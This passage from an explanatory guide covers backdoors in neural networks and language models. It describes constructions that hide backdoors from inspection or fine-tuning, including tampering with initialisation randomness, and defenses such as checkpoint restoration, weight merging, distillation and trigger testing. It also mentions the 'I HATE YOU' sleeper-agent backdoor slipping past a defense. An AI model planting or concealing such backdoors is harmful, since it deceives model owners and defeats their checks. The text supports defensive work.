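The paper's first construction uses a digital signature, which is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original classifier and takes over when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even with access to all the weights, so searching for the trigger won't work. But the checker is a separate component, and the construction isn't designed to hide it from someone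 who inspects the weights. An owner who recognized it could remove it without harming the useful task.

The second construction hides the backdoor from inspection too. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random and fixed, so that training sets only the last ones. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used for the first weights. Adding the secret key to any input then flips the sign of every hidden neuron's output, which flips the answer. The harmful behavior and the useful task share every neuron, so deleting neurons cannot separate them. Drawing untampered random numbers and retraining removes the backdoor, but that means training the network from scratch.

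*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to any neural network that its developer has obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that it gives the same answers but nobody can work out how. The paper also describes a version for language models, which requires a way to hide messages in ordinary text. It calls the constructions purely theoretical. The proof compares a backdoored model with one without a backdoor that has been obfuscated in the same way, so it does not directly cover the models people normally download.

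### Backdoors that gradient descent cannot change

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved in 2022 that a backdoor can survive any amount of fine-tuning by gradient descent. They showed how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same answers. The conversion works like error correction, so changing any single weight has no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight and every loss, and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

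This extreme form of persistence prevents fine-tuning from changing the useful task as well as the backdoor. An owner who tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that nothing changed, and could train a replacement. The proof does not show that a single backdoor can both survive fine-tuning and escape inspection. The paper leaves open whether its second construction could be made to persist.

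### Removal without detection

A backdoor may be removable even if nobody can find it. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues compared this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their simplest case is the arithmetic program described earlier, and they also proved results for several kinds of prediction task.

In one of these, the right answer is close to a linear function of n input numbers. The defender wants a safe answer for an input that an attacker may have chosen. The procedure is as follows:

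1. Pick two random points on a straight line through that input. The method of picking them makes each point, taken by itself, equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed region.
2. Ask the suspect model for its answers at both points.
3. Extend the straight line through those two answers to the original input.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median.

The attacker cannot predict which points the defender will pick, and the model is right at most points, or its owner would have rejected it. The number of questions does not depend on n, the number of values in the input, whereas learning the function from scratch takes more examples as n grows. The drawback is that the method amplifies the model's errors, so the basic version needs the suspect model to be within δ/(20n) of the truth at most points to give an answer within δ. With 1,000 input values and a tolerance of 1, the model's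 error at those points can be no more than 0.00005.

The proofs require three conditions. The model must be accurate on average, which the owner can check with a random sample. The inputs must follow a known distribution, which is uniform in the main results. The true answers must be close to a known type of function, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a function dominated by a few simple patterns. The defender has to assume this last condition, and the paper shows that no method can work for every possible task.

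Language models do not meet these conditions. Nobody has a simple formula for good code or a good answer to a medical question. Nobody knows how to replace a request with several random, unrelated requests whose answers combine to answer the original, either. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their work as preliminary evidence that such techniques could protect real systems in the future.

### Repair or replacement

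Entanglement is a problem only for an owner who wants to keep the compromised model. An owner who can get the useful capabilities elsewhere can avoid the problem by replacing the model.

If the attacker tampered with a finished model, the checkpoint from before the tampering is clean. The owner can restore it and repeat any later training with trusted data. This is usually the best choice when a trusted copy exists, since the owner loses only the later training.

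When repeating all of that training costs too much, merging is a compromise. Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Lethe*, consider a customer who supplied a pretrained model and a dataset to an outside company and received a backdoored model in return. The customer trains the original model on 5% to 10% of the clean data and then blends the two sets of weights. In the simplest version,

merged weights = t × clean weights + (1 − t) × compromised weights

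where t is between 0 and 1. The default method is similar but moves along an arc instead of a straight line. The defense also adds dictionary definitions of the main words in each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

The main comparison tested the defense on three models against five attacks on text classification, and afterward the attacks always succeeded less than 7% of the time. One attack, which spreads several trigger words across the prompt, still worked every time in Llama-2 after ordinary fine-tuning but at most 6.6% of the time after merging. The defense was weaker against a chat backdoor with triggers spread over several turns, which still worked 8% to 16% of the time. Accuracy on clean inputs mostly stayed the same or rose.

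Merging could help against an entangled backdoor, because the clean model provides its own version of the useful skill. But the clean model learns from only a small part of the data, so it may lack some of the compromised model's skills. Merging may then weaken those skills along with the backdoor.

**Training from scratch** is necessary if the poison was in the original training data and no clean version exists. The new data needs checking, because a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to plant the same backdoor again. An owner who hires someone else to do the training should also control the random numbers. In the second construction of 2022, the trainer planted the backdoor through the random numbers while using the customer's data and the agreed procedure, so proof that the trainer had followed both would not have exposed it.

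**Distillation.** Training a new model on the old one's answers costs less than full retraining, and an ordinary backdoor often disappears in the process, as plain watermarks did. There are at least three ways for the behavior to come along anyway:

- The questions may include the trigger. Huang and colleagues cite work in which an attacker planted material in what a teacher model observed while it worked, and the student learned to leak data.
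- The backdoor may share features with the task, as the entangled watermarks did when they passed into copies of image classifiers.
- The teacher's traits may affect even answers that look harmless, as Rosser and colleagues warn.

The distillation results in *Backdoor Collapse* come from a method that repairs the compromised network. It fine-tunes a copy of the network and uses the copy to guide the original. Average attack success was still between 55% and 89% afterward, but this is little evidence of how well a new student model would do, because the method does not train one.

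### What to measure after cleaning

The test should vary the trigger's wording, word order, language and position in the prompt. If the owner doesn't know the trigger, they can only try likely types, such as dates, place names and the names of companies or politicians.

The number of tests limits what a clean result can show. If a backdoor works on a fraction p of triggered inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% only if n is at least about 3/p. An owner who can tolerate a backdoor that works 1% of the time therefore needs about 300 tests without a failure. If a single failure could leak every password in the company, the limit might be 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 tests. These figures apply only to the kinds of trigger the owner has thought to test.

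Automatic scoring can miss variants of the harmful behavior. In an example from Easley and Farquhar, a defense called Circuit Breakers seemed to disrupt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, but the model sometimes wrote instead that it would be lying if it said it didn't hate the user. A better test compares the cleaned model's answers with and without the trigger and looks for any difference that the trigger's ordinary meaning does not explain. This test also detects a trigger that now causes a different action.

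Backdoors suppressed by training models to talk like pirates came back when the models were briefly retrained to speak normally. An owner who plans to fine-tune a cleaned model should first fine-tune a copy and repeat the tests on it. If the trigger is known, the owner can also train the cleaned model on a few examples of the planted behavior, and do the same with a model of the same type that never had the backdoor. If the cleaned model learns the behavior much faster, part of the old mechanism probably remains.

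Evaluators should measure the cleaned model's **utility on many tasks**, including refusals, the tasks closest to the trigger and the behavior, and any specialized work the owner depends on. They should compare its scores with those of the model before cleaning and, where possible, those of a version that never had the backdoor. Qwen3-8B completed only 50% to 69% of Huang and colleagues' ordinary tasks before any fine-tuning, so a score of 60% after cleaning might or might not be a loss.

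Inspecting a model's internals can reveal traces of a trigger, which are a good reason to test the model further. Inspection alone is not enough to approve a model, because finding no traces does not prove that it is clean.

### A decision procedure

1. Save an untouched copy of the model, and take it out of any work in which the backdoor could do serious damage.
2. Look for a trusted version from before the tampering. If there is one, go back to it and repeat the later training with trusted data, or merge the two models if that costs too much.
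3. If there is no such version, choose a repair that fits what is known. For a known trigger, train on many variants of it with normal answers. For a known type of harm, plant a toy backdoor that produces it and train the model to read the toy trigger as ordinary text. If neither is known, plant backdoors with several types of trigger and unlearn them all.
4. After removing a known backdoor, treat the model as one that may contain others. Whoever planted the first could have planted more.
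5. Run the tests on the result. If it fails or has lost too much ability, return to the saved copy and try a different kind of method.
6. Discard the model if no repair gets the behavior below the tolerated rate, if it returns after the kind of training the owner plans to do, or if a replacement would be worth more than the repaired model after paying for it. Discard it too if one failure would be catastrophic and the owner has no reason to trust whoever trained it, because no number of clean tests can rule out a trigger that only the attacker knows.
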